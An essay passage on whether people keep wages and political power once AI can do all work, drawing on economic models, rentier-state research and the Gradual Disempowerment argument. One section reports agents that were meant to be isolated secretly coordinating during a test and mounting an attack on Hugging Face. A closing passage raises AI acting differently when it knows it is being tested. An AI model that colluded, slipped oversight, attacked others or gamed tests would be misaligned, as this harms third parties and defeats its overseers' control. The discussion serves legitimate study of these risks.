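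Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages. If a computer could do someone's job, that person's work would be worth the computing power it freed for other uses. Average wages would end up higher than they were before AI could do every job. Restrepo's model has no fixed supply of land and assumes computing power grows without limit, which largely explains the disagreement with Barnett.

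But even good wages might not give people much power. Suppose computers could do a thousand times as much work as all the people alive. In Restrepo's model, wages would then be at most about 0.1% of total income, so a strike by every worker in the world would hardly affect a ruler. People might live comfortably but depend entirely on others to respect their property.

The same figures suggest that a ruler could support everyone with a very small share of output. If people needed 1% of output to live well, even a slightly generous ruler might provide it. Yudkowsky replies that a powerful AI would not give up even a tiny share of its resources for a goal it did not have. He compares this to asking a man with $170 billion for $77, which he can easily afford but still has to want to pay. When people need few resources but are of little use to a ruler, their fate depends mainly on what the ruler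 values.

### Taxes, soldiers and rights

Human rulers may also stop needing most people. Tilly argued that European rulers often granted rights to get taxes and soldiers from people who would otherwise resist. In 1297 Edward I of England wanted money for a war in France, and his barons' opposition led him to agree not to levy certain taxes without the realm's consent. In 1918, during a war that required millions of soldiers, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men aged 21 or over, and to men aged 19 or 20 who had served in the war.

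Being needed does not always help people. Russian landowners needed peasants to work their fields, so a 1649 law tied the peasants to the land. As Athens suggested, people gain rights when a ruler both needs them and knows they can refuse to cooperate. Barons with castles could refuse a king more safely than serfs could refuse a landowner.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove the need for people without anyone planning it. If AI did most of the work, governments would get most of their revenue from its profits and have less reason to educate workers or encourage human invention. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders. If AI also drafted and interpreted laws, people might be unable to understand them without asking another AI.

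Each step in replacing officials and soldiers with AI could look sensible on its own. A country that kept humans in these jobs might fall behind one that did not, and voters might welcome faster services and less corruption. AI systems could therefore come to govern a country without seizing power and without any single system being in charge, even while elected politicians stayed in office.

Kulveit and colleagues also point out a problem with the usual remedy for lost wages, which is for the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the government for money, and it would no longer need their taxes. The payments could solve the economic problem but weaken people politically, especially if officials could stop paying anyone who protested.

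Carvalho describes what might happen if a small elite owned the machines. A feudal lord treated his peasants as inferiors, but he needed them to grow food, and he needed a steward, a butcher and a blacksmith. A rich family with capable robots could do without all of them. It might convert its car factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house. The family would then sell nothing and pay no wages, so a government would have few transactions to tax.

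In Carvalho's worst case, the elite has no reason to pay for other people's schools, healthcare or basic income. Once machines could provide the same services as those people using less energy, the elite might eventually see no reason for them to exist. This is the same calculation as in the example of the person whose work was worth 5, except that a human makes the decision.

This scenario seems too pessimistic about how rich people behave. They often disagree with one another, and many care about people who are no use to them. Wealthy countries already spend a lot on people too old or ill to work, but this is weak evidence about how a ruler would treat people with no political power, because pensioners can vote and most people expect to become pensioners.

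### Oil-rich states

Some governments already get most of their revenue from an industry that employs few of their people. Researchers call these countries rentier states, and oil exporters are the best-known examples. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states to argue that a government gives less attention to its people when it does not need their taxes. An oil-exporting government can use its oil money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal.

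The political scientist Michael Ross found support for this in 2001, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for income and other differences. He also found some evidence that low taxes and high government spending reduced pressure for democracy, and that oil wealth helped governments pay for repression.

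Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the effect in 2011. They argued that oil-rich dictatorships might have been dictatorships even without oil, so they tracked the same countries over long periods, in some cases starting in the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. In some tests, the countries became more democratic.

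In 2014 Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely since about 1980. A plausible explanation is that foreign companies took much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries, and rulers could not live on money that went to someone else. By the same reasoning, a country full of foreign-owned AI data centres might give its government little independence from its taxpayers.

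Oil does not seem to destroy an established democracy easily. Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that people should secure their rights before a government stops needing their taxes.

Oil-rich rulers also differ widely in how they treat their people. Kuwait gives its citizens free healthcare and employs many of them in government jobs. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per person after it began exporting oil in the 1990s, but most of its people stayed poor. Rulers who do not need taxes can therefore be generous, although some are generous partly out of fear. In early 2011, as protests brought down the governments of Tunisia and Egypt, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and other benefits.

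AI could make rulers less afraid of protests. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues that found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Oil-rich rulers still need human soldiers, and many depend on foreign workers. No ruler of an oil state has been able to do without all of these people, so the evidence from oil states probably understates how independent an AI-enabled ruler could become.

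### AI agents that cooperated without permission

AI systems have already organised themselves on a small scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working separately found a way to communicate during a test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

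This was still very far from governing. The agents were trying to get a passing score on the test, and their activity faded within days as their runs ended. They held no territory, collected no income and ruled nobody. They also depended on OpenAI's computers. HTS, by comparison, spent years paying fighters, running courts and defending a province before it took over Syria.

Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate the incident, called it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The incident matters for Thompson's argument because people can escape a bad AI only if other AIs compete with it. The OpenAI agents cooperated even though their developers had meant to keep them apart. But they had much the same goal, and AIs with conflicting goals might have more trouble working together.

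### How to tell who is right

Data on prices and wages could settle part of the disagreement. If AI and robots could do most jobs for less than the cost of a person's food and housing, people could not earn enough to live on, despite comparative advantage. Barnett would expect the cost of land and energy to rise faster than wages in the long run, whereas Restrepo would expect wages to hold up. A few years of rising wages would not prove Barnett wrong, because he thinks wages could rise before they fall.

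Researchers could also follow countries where taxes on AI companies replace taxes on wages, to see whether their governments cut spending on schools or restrict elections. The dispute over oil suggests that they should compare each country with its own past and check that the government controls the new revenue. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring AI's share of the economy and how many major business decisions AI systems make.

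It is harder to find out how an AI would treat people it did not need. Developers could put AI systems in charge of simulated economies where some people cost more than they produce, and see whether the systems keep supporting them. A good result would be encouraging, but an AI might behave differently if it realised it was being tested. Researchers would also have to check whether it still supported people when confident nobody could punish it.

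The number of people a ruler needs also matters. If ten million workers were enough to keep the chip factories and power plants running, the ruler would have a practical reason to look after them and perhaps their families, but not the other eight billion people.
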